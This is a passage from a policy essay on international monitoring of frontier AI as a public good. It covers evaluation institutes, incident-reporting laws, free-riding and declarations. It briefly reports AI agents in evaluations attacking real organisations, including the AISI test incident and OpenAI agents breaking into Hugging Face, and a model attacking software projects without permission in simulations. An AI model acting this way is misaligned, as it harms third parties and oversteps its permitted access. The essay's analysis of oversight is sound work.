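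Some international agreements need less enforcement than others. Wulfsohn's essay uses a scheme from the economist Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, which sorts global public goods by what countries have to do to supply them. For some goods, countries only have to do the same thing, as with standards for measuring time. Barrett calls this coordination and considers it easy to enforce once enough countries have joined. Other goods require countries to refrain from something each might like to do, such as testing nuclear weapons. Barrett calls this mutual restraint, and it is hard to enforce because each country may gain by breaking the agreement.

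Wulfsohn thought friendly AI would need mutual restraint, since a government that controlled a superintelligent system might use it to benefit its own country or political allies. Wulfsohn assumed that governments would lead AI development, but companies have led it instead, and the essay did not classify monitoring. Monitoring involves both coordination and mutual restraint. A common format for tests needs coordination, and Apollo Research had its own reasons for adopting Inspect. Sharing incident reports is closer to mutual restraint, because each government would like the others to be frank while it keeps quiet about its own companies' failures.

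### The seven parts at two levels

The table below classifies each of the seven parts of the monitoring infrastructure twice. The middle column assumes a government that makes good use of its powers to tax and compel, which no government yet does for all seven. The right-hand column assumes that countries share only what they choose to.

| Part | Within a country | Between countries |
|---|---|---|
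| Published disclosures | Public good | Public good |
| Evaluation tools | Public good once released | Public good once released |
| Evaluators' capacity | Private good, which the government can allocate | Private good, which its owner may lend |
| Pre-release testing | Club good, with members that the law can choose | Club good, with members that the developer and its government choose |
| Incident reports | Public good, if everyone affected has a right to a warning | **Club good** |
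| Usage data | Public good, in the form of official statistics | **Club good** |
| Records of chips and data centres | Club good among government agencies | **Club good among allies, private good between rivals** |

**Incident reports** become a different class of good between states because the right to a warning usually stops at the border. A health regulator that learns of a faulty scheduling agent can alert every hospital in the country through a channel that only hospitals can read, so everyone in the country who needs the warning gets it. A hospital abroad that uses the same agent will hear of the fault only if the regulator chooses to tell that hospital's government. Public incident databases don't have this problem, but they contain few near-misses.

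**Usage data** change class because a government may be unable to compel the companies that hold the data to share them. A government could require companies that host AI models on its territory to supply figures, then publish totals by industry and region. But if Kenyans mostly use models that run in American data centres, Kenya's statistics office would have to get its figures from American companies. Kenya could make disclosure a condition of doing business there, but a company might give up a small market rather than comply. Kenyans could read published American statistics for free, but those might contain nothing about Kenya.

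**Records of chips and data centres** are mostly closed even at home, because they contain commercial secrets and could help saboteurs. Several agencies can still use the same record without making it less useful to the others. The export office can look for smuggled chips while the energy ministry plans for demand from data centres. Between rival states, however, the record is a private good, because it is closed and one reader can make it less useful to another. For example, a government may know which companies are buying chips for a rival's military. If the rival discovers how much the government knows, it can switch to other suppliers.

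Governments increasingly treat chips as a security matter. In May 2026 Norway joined Pax Silica, a US-led group concerned with the supply chains for chips and AI. ArcticToday's *Norway joins the Pax Silica initiative* lists 14 members, including India, Japan, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates but not China. It reports that Norway joined to strengthen cooperation on technology and economic security. Members of such a group might share chip records with one another and withhold them from everyone else.

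Even rival governments would have a reason to show each other their records if they agreed to limit the computing power they used for AI. Each would want to see the other's records, which would help both sides keep the agreement. Estimates by independent researchers are also public, both nationally and internationally.

Evaluators' capacity and pre-release testing remain the same type of good internationally, but somebody else decides who gets them. A British minister can reassign AISI's staff, while a Kenyan minister can only ask to borrow them. A law can guarantee a country's own regulator access to a model, but Britain's loss of access in September depended on a decision in Washington.

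### Why published disclosure crosses borders

Rows about something a state has already published do not change class. A government cannot realistically limit a published document to its own residents, as it can with street lighting. California's law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. A regulator in Dhaka can read the same document as one in Sacramento, even though Bangladesh has no such law and contributed nothing to enforcing California's.

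In the example of two countries with five developers each, if only one country requires near-miss reports and publishes them, each of its developers gains 2.5 from the five reports and loses 2 by filing its own, for a net gain of 0.5. Because of the spillover, each developer in the other country gains 2.5 without filing anything, so that country gains five times as much as the one with the law.

The country with the law would still be better off than if it had done nothing. It would gain nothing by sharing the reports only with its own companies, unless it wanted to hold foreign competitors back. Publication may also help it find errors. A Norwegian researcher who finds a mistake in a document that California required can point it out, and Californians can read the correction.

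But a government that wants to keep information from a rival has to keep it from most of its own citizens too. If CAISI published an evaluation for American hospitals and banks, Chinese developers would have it the same day. This may help explain why CAISI was reportedly told to stop publishing evaluations of advanced models, an instruction officials linked to national security. Blomquist and colleagues observe that countries might keep safety tools private to preserve a technological lead, even though sharing them would make AI safer for everyone. That secrecy also harms people at home. Warning domestic hospitals confidentially would avoid some of this harm, but the warning could leak.

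Published disclosure is a global public good because anyone can read it, but its value varies greatly by country. California's legislators, for instance, had little reason to require disclosure of how a model behaves in Swahili.

### What countries supply together

By late 2026 three international projects were producing free material on what AI can do and how to test it.

| | Who takes part | Main output in 2026 | Who can use it |
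|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US | Guide to automated testing (July) | Anyone |
| *International AI Safety Report* | More than 100 experts, with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations | Second edition (February) | Anyone |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts from every region | Preliminary report (July) | Anyone |

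The Network's purpose has narrowed since it began. According to the UK government, leaders at a 2024 summit in Seoul agreed that it would share information about models' capabilities and risks, and monitor "AI harms and safety incidents". In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from its name and concentrated on the science of measurement, with Britain as coordinator (UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). Members may still exchange findings in private, but their published work is mostly about methods.

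Their main publication is the free guide for outside evaluators, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It recommends scoring every model's answers in the same way, but allows evaluators to prompt models differently to find out the most each can do. A prompt that suits one model may make another look incapable. The guide also recommends having people mark a sample of the answers to check the automatic marking.

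The guide does not cover tests of AI agents, attempts to get past a model's safeguards, or the interpretation of results. A bank regulator in Nairobi could use it to run a test, but would need other help to decide what score should cause alarm. The gap on agents is significant because agents caused the break-ins and false reports of summer 2026. Members have done some work on agents. The Australian Government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes a joint exercise, led by Britain, Singapore and Japan, that tested agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity risks. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that future guidance will pay particular attention to agents.

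Barrett's distinction helps explain why the Network has published more about methods than about incidents. Every member gains if other countries' test results are comparable with its own, and members can agree on how to score answers without revealing secrets. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* finds a similar pattern among governments generally, which regulate AI in different ways but increasingly agree that today's evaluations fall short.

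Members also try to shape the common method to their own advantage. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses CAISI, announced that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network. It added that an early consensus among members reflected much of CAISI's own work. The other members may still benefit, since the guide builds on a draft that CAISI had already paid to write. But the announcement suggests that the United States takes part because it benefits, and it could withdraw if that changed.

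The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, reviews the evidence on general-purpose AI. AISI provides the secretariat, so British taxpayers help pay for a document that every government can download, including those with too few AI specialists to review thousands of papers themselves.

**The UN panel** covers more subjects. Its preliminary report of 1 July deals with seven areas, including security, the economy, human rights and child safety. Bengio also co-chairs this panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, described the report as independent science "drawn from every region, and available to every government" (Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026)). The panel's website is in all six official UN languages, which makes its work easier to use in countries where few officials read English.

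When everyone uses the same document, its mistakes can also spread widely. Salvaggio (2026) argues in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train the systems. Governments that copy that definition into their laws may find it harder to hold developers responsible. Whether or not this criticism is fair, the risk of spreading mistakes is a reason to want more than one international assessment, even though two cost more than one and all readers could use the same one.

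Open international reports cannot make up for national secrecy. Neither group of experts can demand a model from a developer or an incident report from a government, so both depend largely on what others have disclosed. If a state stops publishing its evaluations, the international reviews will have less evidence, and their readers may not realise what is missing.

### The Finnish–Norwegian call and the Paris declaration

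In September 2026 Finland and Norway led an attempt to get governments to do more. President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) has three main demands:

- Companies should have to test models before releasing them, and should give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
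- UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when AI reaches certain levels of capability.

On 21 September the signatories were leaders or ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. By the next day there were 21 countries, according to *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU* (Stanciuc, 2026). The signatories included Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed.

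The absence of the United States and China matters most for the demand for testing. Most signatories have no frontier developer, so they were asking for tests on models made in countries that had not signed. The European Commission is in a stronger position because it can enforce the AI Act against foreign companies that sell models in the EU. The others could share their own incident reports without waiting for the United States or China, but those reports would come from users of the models rather than the developers.

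Only half of the Network's ten members were among the call's signatories on 21 September: Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the EU, through the Commission. Countries that agree on how to test models may still disagree about whether to make testing compulsory.

On 9 November the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted a meeting that produced a further declaration, this time with companies among the signatories. The Canadian prime minister's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also listed four civil-society groups and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. A day later, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, making nine countries, but listed only nine companies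 because the Japanese developer Sakana AI was no longer included. The Dutch version also added verification to the areas that need "tangible and immediate results".

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign the Paris Call. China, Google and Meta did not sign it either, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), which also reported that the French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration was too weak.

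The declaration's most useful promise for countries without their own testers is that the signatories will publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format, in a repository open to everyone. That would be a global public good, and the standard format would make it easier to compare results from different countries. But the declaration does not define "non-sensitive", so each signatory can presumably decide what to leave out, and a developer may consider its worst results the most sensitive. The declaration also does not settle who will run and pay for the repository.

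The other promises are more cautious. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". The signatories recognise the value of sharing information on serious incidents and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help. The declaration sets no penalty for breaking any of these promises, so CeSIA's criticism seems fair. Still, companies hold most of the information that outsiders need, and a public promise gives journalists and customers a standard to judge them by. Anthropic and OpenAI were able to make that promise even though their home government did not.

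### Can national systems grow into a global one in time?

Blomquist and colleagues suggest a "local first" approach, in which governments could start domestically. They argue that public goods in nuclear power, aviation and food safety often emerged nationally or regionally before they became international. Worries about particular airlines led to national rules, and eventually to international arrangements for certifying aircraft. Outbreaks of contaminated food led to regional responses that contributed to global standards.

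A government that provides this infrastructure nationally can use its existing taxes, courts and inspectors without persuading anyone abroad. It is also clear who is responsible if the system fails. Blomquist and colleagues warn that governments may dilute that responsibility when they describe a problem as global from the beginning.

Norway is following something like this path. On 12 November it signed a statement of intent with Britain. Under the statement, Norway's national hub, AI Norway, will seek closer cooperation with AISI on testing models and assessing risks. The statement is not binding, but the two governments hope to follow it with a more specific memorandum (Xinhua's *Norway, Britain agree to deepen AI cooperation* (2026)). Norway will also make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's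 *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). Estonia or Iceland could then benefit from expertise that neither is likely to build alone.

The historical examples are less encouraging about how quickly countries act. Countries did not adopt the international Convention on Nuclear Safety until 1994, 15 years after the accident at Three Mile Island. They may not have that long to act on AI. *Global Call for AI Red Lines* warns that human control of AI will become increasingly difficult in the coming years. The UN panel points out that by the time evidence about a risk is clear, it may be too late to act on it. Blomquist and colleagues themselves accept that advanced AI may pose "rapid, borderless risks", and that adding safety measures after a system is in use will probably be much harder.

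The Network's record supports this worry. It took about 20 months from its founding in November 2024 to complete its first guide, which does not cover agents. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 less than three months after Mythos 5.

But a global institution would probably take longer to create than a national one, so a lack of time is not in itself a reason to start with one. The September call asked UN members only to "explore" the idea. Britain had a working institute within months of deciding to set one up, and other countries now use its software. For testers, tools and disclosure laws, starting nationally seems both faster and easier.

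A more serious weakness is that the most important national systems have to be in particular countries. Almost every country had airlines or airports to regulate, and could refuse landing rights to a foreign airline it distrusted. Few have a frontier developer, and it is hard to block an AI model that people can use over the internet or download. If the United States and China do not monitor their own developers well and share what they find, good systems in Norway and Kenya can only partly make up for it. Norway plans to work with AISI, for instance, but will learn less about American models that way if AISI loses access again.

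"Local first" is in any case a poor fit for warnings about fast-moving harm, because attackers can exploit some flaws everywhere within hours, before national reporting systems could merge. The nuclear precedent is more hopeful. Countries adopted a treaty on notifying one another of nuclear accidents only five months after the Chernobyl explosion of April 1986 spread radioactive material across Europe. The treaty imposed a narrow duty and did not require countries to agree on how to run a reactor.

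Governments could set up something similar for AI before a disaster, with a contact point in each country and a short list of incidents to report at once. It would be cheap and would not need a common regulator or common laws. But each government would have to tell its rivals promptly about failures at its own companies, and other governments would have no reliable way to make it do so.

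## Unequal capabilities: how contributions combine and who free-rides

Contributions to monitoring infrastructure combine in different ways, which affects how much each state's contribution matters and how tempted it is to leave the work to others. If one country in fifty withholds its incident reports, the rest still have most of the data. But if one lets a developer release a model that will help anyone build a weapon, careful testing in the other forty-nine may achieve very little.

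### Sum, minimum or maximum

In the example of ten states paying for an evaluation, money from any of them helped equally. Economists traditionally assumed that all public goods worked this way. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other possibilities. If *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on are the contributions and *X* is the amount of the good that everyone ends up with, the three rules are:

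- Additive good: *X* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ
- Weakest-link good: *X* = the smallest of *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ
- Best-shot good: *X* = the largest of *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ

Cuts in carbon emissions are additive, because a tonne cut anywhere counts the same. A sea wall around an island is a weakest-link good if each household builds its own stretch, because the water comes in at the lowest point. The search for a cure is close to best-shot, because patients everywhere can use the best treatment and have little need for the second best.

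Suppose three states contribute 5, 3 and 1. The table shows what happens if the largest or the smallest contributor adds one more unit.

| Contributions | Additive | Weakest-link | Best-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1 | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 10 | 1 | 6 |
| 5, 3, 2 | 10 | 2 | 5 |

Hirshleifer concluded that undersupply tends to be milder for a weakest-link good than for an additive good, and worse for a best-shot good than for an additive one. A household that skimps on its stretch of the sea wall floods its own home along with everyone else's, so it cannot leave the job to its neighbours. With a best-shot good, any contribution smaller than the largest adds nothing, so every state except the leader has a reason to give nothing. The leader ignores the benefit to the others and contributes too little.

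Harrison and Hirshleifer tested these predictions in a laboratory in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* and found strong support for them. Their participants made decisions in turn, so later players could respond to earlier choices, but governments often have to decide without knowing what others will do.

### Which rule fits which part

Few parts of the monitoring infrastructure follow one rule exactly, and some follow different rules for different purposes.

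| Part | Closest rule | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Published disclosures | Additive | Well: each document covers another model |
| Evaluation tools | Best-shot | Well for software and methods, less well for test questions |
| Evaluators' capacity | Additive | Well, if the teams can do each other's work |
| Pre-release testing of one model | Best-shot | Doubtful: testers may look for different dangers |
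| Pre-release testing across all developers | Weakest-link | Well for deliberate misuse, badly for accidents |
| Incident reports | Additive | Well for finding patterns, badly for urgent warnings |
| Usage data | Additive | Fairly well, though the largest companies matter most |
| Records of chips and data centres | Weakest-link | Well for checking a limit on computing, otherwise additive |

Incident reports are additive because each one gives analysts another event to compare with the rest. If ten countries each send 100 reports, the database has 1,000, and losing one country's reports leaves 900. Urgent warnings are closer to best-shot. If a flaw lets strangers take over a hospital's scheduling agent, the developer may be able to start a repair from one detailed report but not from ten vague ones.

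Coverage of developers is the hardest case, because the right rule depends on how the harm comes about. For accidents, the weakest-link rule exaggerates the damage done by one gap in coverage. Suppose ten developers are each about to release a model with a 5 per cent chance of causing a serious accident, and that testing would always prevent it. With no testing, the chance of at least one accident is about 40 per cent. Testing nine of the ten models cuts it to 5 per cent, which is most of the benefit of testing them all.

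Now suppose that all ten models would help someone make a biological weapon unless testers found the problem and the developer fixed it. If only nine developers fix their models, an attacker can use the tenth, so covering nine developers prevents hardly more of this kind of harm than covering none.

The tenth model may be less capable than the others, which limits the damage for a while. AISI found in 2026 that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A programme that tested only the leading closed models would therefore give defenders a few months before attackers could download a similarly capable model, and that delay appears to be shrinking.

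Blomquist and colleagues apply the weakest-link rule more widely, to basic safety capabilities and to monitoring wherever companies develop or deploy AI. They compare this with disease control, which needs surveillance in every country because an outbreak can start anywhere and cross borders. The comparison suits countries with capable developers, but is weaker for countries that only use AI, because if a Kenyan hospital fails to report an incident, reports from hospitals elsewhere are still useful.

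Other governments can also fill some gaps in AI monitoring without permission. Testers can examine any model they can download or buy access to, whereas health officials need a foreign country's consent to set up clinics there. In July 2026 AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it was less capable at hacking than the leading closed American models. But such tests usually begin after a model is released, and nobody can withdraw a model whose weights are public.

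A new testing method is the clearest example of a best-shot good. Once one team has found a reliable way to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities, all the others can use it instead of their own inferior methods. Blomquist and colleagues suggest concentrating resources on such breakthroughs, provided everyone can use the results. But nobody knows in advance which team will succeed. If each of three teams working independently has a 20 per cent chance of finding the method, there is a 49 per cent chance that at least one will, so some duplication is worth paying for.

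A thorough test of a single model is also partly a best-shot good. Cheap tests can miss what a model can do, and AISI warned in July that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). If a model needs a week of computing to break into a network, ten governments that each stop the test after an hour will all miss the danger. They would learn more by jointly paying for one long test. But if one government tests for hacking and another for biological weapons, their findings add up.

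### When one state pays for everybody

Suppose a testing centre costs 60 and publishes everything it finds. It is worth 80 to a large state, 30 to a medium-sized one and 10 to a small one. The large state will build the centre alone, because it gains 20 even after paying the full cost. The medium-sized and small states pay nothing and gain 30 and 10.

The two smaller states are free-riding, but the centre still exists and all three states are better off. The large state might reasonably complain that the arrangement is unfair. If the three shared the cost in proportion to their benefits, they would pay 40, 15 and 5.

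Now suppose that the centre is worth only 50 to the large state. No state will build it alone, although it costs 60 and is worth 90 to the three of them together. A payment of just over 10 from the medium-sized state would persuade the large state to build it, and would leave the medium-sized state almost 20 better off. But the medium-sized state may suspect that the large one really values the centre at 80 and is holding out for a contribution. If it refuses to pay and its suspicion is wrong, the centre will not be built.

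The economist Mancur Olson, in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough from a public good to supply it alone. The three states are a privileged group when the centre is worth 80 to the large state, but not when it is worth 50. A change of government in the large state could turn one case into the other, because the outcome depends on how much its leaders think the centre is worth.

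Blomquist and colleagues think a great power might set and enforce AI safety standards mainly for its own benefit, keep its technological lead, and still make other countries safer. They add that great powers acting separately may also intensify the race between them, which would undo some of this safety benefit.

Olson and fellow economist Richard Zeckhauser applied similar reasoning to military alliances in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966). To illustrate, suppose that states can buy several evaluations of an AI model at a price of 4 each. A large state values successive evaluations at 9, 7, 5 and 3, and a small state values each at half as much.

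| Evaluation | Worth to large state | Worth to small state | Worth to both | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 4 |
| Second | 7 | 3.5 | 10.5 | 4 |
| Third | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 4 |
| Fourth | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 4 |

The large state buys three evaluations and stops, because a fourth is worth only 3 to it. The small state would have bought one on its own, but it buys none because it can read the large state's three for free. It gets a third of the total benefit and pays nothing. A fourth evaluation would be worth slightly more to the two states together than it costs, but neither will buy it.

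Olson and Zeckhauser found a similar pattern in NATO. In 1964 its larger members generally spent a bigger share of their national income on defence than the smaller ones. The larger members' share of the cost was also greater than their share of the benefit. The theory covers only benefits that all allies share, so a country that also wants an army for its own purposes, such as holding on to colonies, will spend more than the theory predicts.

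### When everybody depends on the least able

A large state cannot make up for other states' low effort on a weakest-link good by doing more of the work itself. Suppose three states each have to monitor the developers on their own territory, and each gains 10 times the lowest effort among the three. A unit of effort costs 2 in each of two rich states, which already have trained staff, and 12 in a poorer state, which would have to recruit experts from abroad.

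The poorer state would lose 2 on every unit, so it supplies nothing. The lowest effort is then zero whatever the rich states do, so they have no reason to contribute either. All three go without a good that would be worth 30 per unit and cost 16.

If each rich state pays the poorer one 1.5 per unit, the poorer state's cost falls from 12 to 9 and it gains 1. Each rich state now spends 3.5 per unit, including the subsidy, and gains 6.5. So helping the poorer state is in the rich states' own interest. *On the voluntary provision of “weakest‐link” public goods* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2019) reaches a similar result in a more general model, in which lower costs for even one contributor benefit everyone.

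The subsidy creates two new problems. Either rich state could pay the full 3 per unit and still gain 5, so each may wait for the other to do it. The poorer state also has a reason to exaggerate its costs. If a unit costs it 8, it would gain 2 without a subsidy, but it can get one by claiming the cost is 12.

Under the weakest-link rule, even states that would all gain from contributing may contribute nothing, because a government that expects another to do nothing would waste any effort of its own. Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2026), in *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, point to "overwhelming experimental evidence" that people playing weakest-link games fail to reach the best outcome, though it seems obvious that everyone should contribute the maximum. This probably doesn't contradict Harrison and Hirshleifer, who found the least free-riding under the same rule. A player can hold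 back out of distrust without trying to free-ride, and taking turns removes much of that distrust.

Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel*, ran experiments in which a group received a benefit only if its contributions reached a threshold that nobody knew exactly. This uncertainty was especially harmful under the weakest-link rule, because other players could not make up for one person's low contribution. Governments that monitor AI are in a similar position, since nobody knows how much testing is enough to prevent a disaster.

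Gudmundsson and Hougaard propose that each player make a binding promise to match the lowest contribution among the others. A state that makes this promise risks little, because it never contributes more than the partner that contributes least. If every state makes this promise, all of them can safely contribute the maximum.

For additive goods, they suggest a promise to match the average of the others' contributions, rounded down. Suppose four states can each pay for up to three evaluations, and three make this promise while the fourth refuses to pay for any. If the three start at 3, the average of the other states' contributions is 2 for each of them, so they drop to 2. The average then falls to 1⅓, so they drop to 1, and after that to 0. The fourth state then has nothing to free-ride on, which gives it a reason to make the promise too.

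Gudmundsson and Hougaard would enforce such promises with computer programs that hold each player's deposit and release the money automatically. That could work for a shared fund, but it would be harder to apply to the monitoring itself, because a government cannot match an effort it cannot measure. Matching also does not help a state with high costs. If the poorer state in the example cannot afford to contribute anything, two rich states that promise to match it will also contribute nothing. The rich states would need to pay the subsidy before the promises could help.

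### What governments spend

Britain spends far more on its national AI institute than the United States does. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, put CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, which implies roughly $80 million for AISI. This does not fit the pattern that Olson and Zeckhauser found in NATO, under which the United States would pay for most of the world's government testing and Britain would be tempted to free-ride.

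The American economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, so Britain spends some 60 times as much relative to its economy. The United States would have to spend about $640 million a year to match that share. The gap would be even larger relative to the size of each country's AI industry, because most of the leading developers are American.

The difference shows in what the two institutes can do. AISI's technical staff has grown from just over 30 researchers in May 2024 to more than 100, and by December 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models. CAISI has lost staff and has no permanent leader. The US government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of CAISI's parent institute is now acting director. The government has also renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for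 Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials.

Two institutes are too few to refute the theory, and their budgets exclude much of the spending on AI testing. American security agencies run classified tests of models' hacking abilities, and American developers pay to test their own models. Britain also gets benefits from AISI that it does not have to share, such as expert advice for ministers and a say in how other countries test AI. The alliance theory predicts that a state will pay extra for such benefits, just as a colonial power paid extra for its army.

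Neglect seems to explain CAISI's small budget better than a deliberate attempt to free-ride on Britain does. Americans do benefit when AISI finds flaws in American models and the developers fix them. But a government that wanted to rely on British testing would have encouraged it, and in September the White House asked companies to hold models back from AISI, seemingly out of a wish for control. OpenAI, by contrast, has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, although CAISI would use them to scrutinise OpenAI's own models.

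Other countries have not left all the work to Britain. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten other countries, including France and Japan, and say that Britain often helped to set them up. This help resembles the subsidy in the example of three states, since it lowers the cost for countries that start late. But having such an organisation does not prove that a government is paying its fair share, and some of the ten may do little testing.

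Blomquist and colleagues suggest that countries that have advanced AI but stand outside the great powers' rivalries could act as "safety entrepreneurs" that develop and share safety measures, though they note that the countries with the most advanced AI are strategic competitors. Britain fits this description fairly well, because it has the testers, gives away its tools and isn't one of the two main rivals. Its weakness is that it has to test other countries' models.

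### Unwilling, unable or shut out

A state may contribute little to AI monitoring because it is free-riding, because it lacks the money or experts, or because another government has shut it out. These cases look alike from the outside but call for different responses.

| Why a state contributes little | Example | What might change it |
|---|---|---|
| It prefers to let others pay | A wealthy country that relies on AISI's reports and has no testers of its own | A promise by others to match what it pays |
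| It lacks the means | A country whose regulators have no expert testers or powerful computers | Money, training or borrowed staff |
| Others have shut it out | Britain, when it could not test Mythos 5.1 | Access to the model |

Kenya probably belongs in the second row. It joined the Network and signed the Finnish–Norwegian call, so its government seems to want to take part. Pressing it to pay as much as Britain would produce very little testing. In September, by contrast, AISI had the staff but did not have the model, so more money would not have helped.

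Free-riding by a wealthy country is harder to prove, because an outsider has to know what monitoring is worth to that country. A wealthy country that uses little AI may gain so little from AISI's reports that it owes almost nothing. A useful test is to offer free training and access to models to a government that has complained about cost. If it declines, its complaints become less believable.

AISI's reports are non-rival, so a country that uses them without contributing leaves no less for others. Free-riding does harm because some tests are never run when too few governments contribute. A country that starts paying should therefore fund something new, such as tests in its own language, unless a test needs repeating to check a doubtful result.

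Exclusion can also prevent free-riding. In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described the reported instruction to CAISI to stop publishing. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. A government in Nairobi or Berlin cannot free-ride on findings it cannot read, so it has to pay for tests that CAISI may already have run. An institute's budget is therefore a poor measure of what it contributes to other countries. If CAISI's funding rose to $640 million and it still published nothing, other countries would benefit only from whatever repairs its tests prompted.

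The joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out in July, after the reported instruction. The instruction may not have applied to Chinese models, or to work with a foreign partner. Either way, other countries learned something from CAISI's testers because Britain was involved.

The three causes can lead to one another. A country that other governments shut out for long enough may become unable to contribute, because its best testers will leave for places where they can work on the newest models. A country that has relied on others for years may have no experts of its own when those countries stop sharing.

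### When the largest supplier stops

AISI's size is an advantage for a best-shot good because one well-funded team can run long, difficult tests that several small teams could not. Its size also means that many people lose out at once if it stops working, as part of it did in the summer of 2026.

On 28 July AISI discovered that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff contained the problem within about an hour, stopped all related tests and cut off internal access to the most capable models. AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October it announced that it could resume most of its evaluation work, after tightening internet access, adding monitoring of tests as they run, and reconsidering how it designs them.

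The interruption lasted about nine weeks, which is short for a security overhaul, but Anthropic and OpenAI released at least four new models in that time. For part of September, AISI had suspended some of its own tests and, for unrelated reasons, the White House had asked companies not to send it new models.

AISI continued some testing. It examined GPT-6 Astra before its release, and on 28 September it published results from simulations. In these, the model attacked software projects without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A simulation is safer than a test on the open internet, but it may not show how a model behaves when the targets are real.

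No other government institute was obviously able to take over the suspended tests. Britain and the United States had agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly, share access to them and exchange staff, and that year they tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI together before release. CAISI therefore seemed the natural substitute, but it had an eighth of AISI's budget and no permanent director. It had also stopped publishing, so other countries might not have seen the results even if it had run every test that AISI missed.

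This does not mean that governments should build a second AISI and keep it in reserve. The testing centre in the earlier example costs 60 and is worth 120 in total to three states. If it is out of action a sixth of the time, the states lose 20. A second centre used only as a backup would save them at most 20 and cost another 60.

The calculation unrealistically assumes that every week of testing is equally valuable. A nine-week gap in which no dangerous model appears may do almost no harm, while a one-week gap could be disastrous if the first model able to shut down a power grid appears during it. Cheaper backup arrangements are also available. An institute in Japan or France could spend most of its time on its own priorities and agree to take over the most urgent tests if AISI had to stop. It would need secure computers and a few trained staff, and developers would have to agree in advance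 to give it access.

The substitute would also have to use different methods from AISI's. AISI said the settings that contributed to the incident, open internet access and disabled developer filters, had been "common practice in frontier AI evaluations". An institute that had copied AISI's methods might have had to pause at the same time.

By December AISI was again publishing results from its harder cyber tests. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network AISI had built. AISI will now need a harder network to tell the next models apart. If another incident stops its work before it builds one, governments that rely on its results will have to judge those models with a test that two existing models have already beaten.

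## Unequal standards: gaps, flight and fairness

A government with excellent testers can still miss an incident if the law does not require the developer to report it. In July 2026, during an internal security evaluation, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but a California official said the breach fell below that state's reporting threshold. New York has passed a law with a much shorter reporting deadline than California's, but it probably would not have covered the breach either.

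### One breach, three sets of rules

The table compares the two state laws with the EU reporting duty. The texts of the state laws come from CounselStack and the New York State Senate's *Section 1422*, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes the EU duty.

| | California | New York, from 1 January 2027 | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What developers must report** | "Critical safety incidents" | "Critical safety incidents", with the same definition | "Serious incidents" |
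| **Deadline** | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| **Who receives the report** | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| **Duty to hold an independent investigation** | None | None | None |
| **Duty to share the lessons** | Yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | Yearly anonymised summary from 2028 | No routine sharing with other developers |

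Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if lives are at risk. The definition they share, set out in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*, covers four kinds of event:

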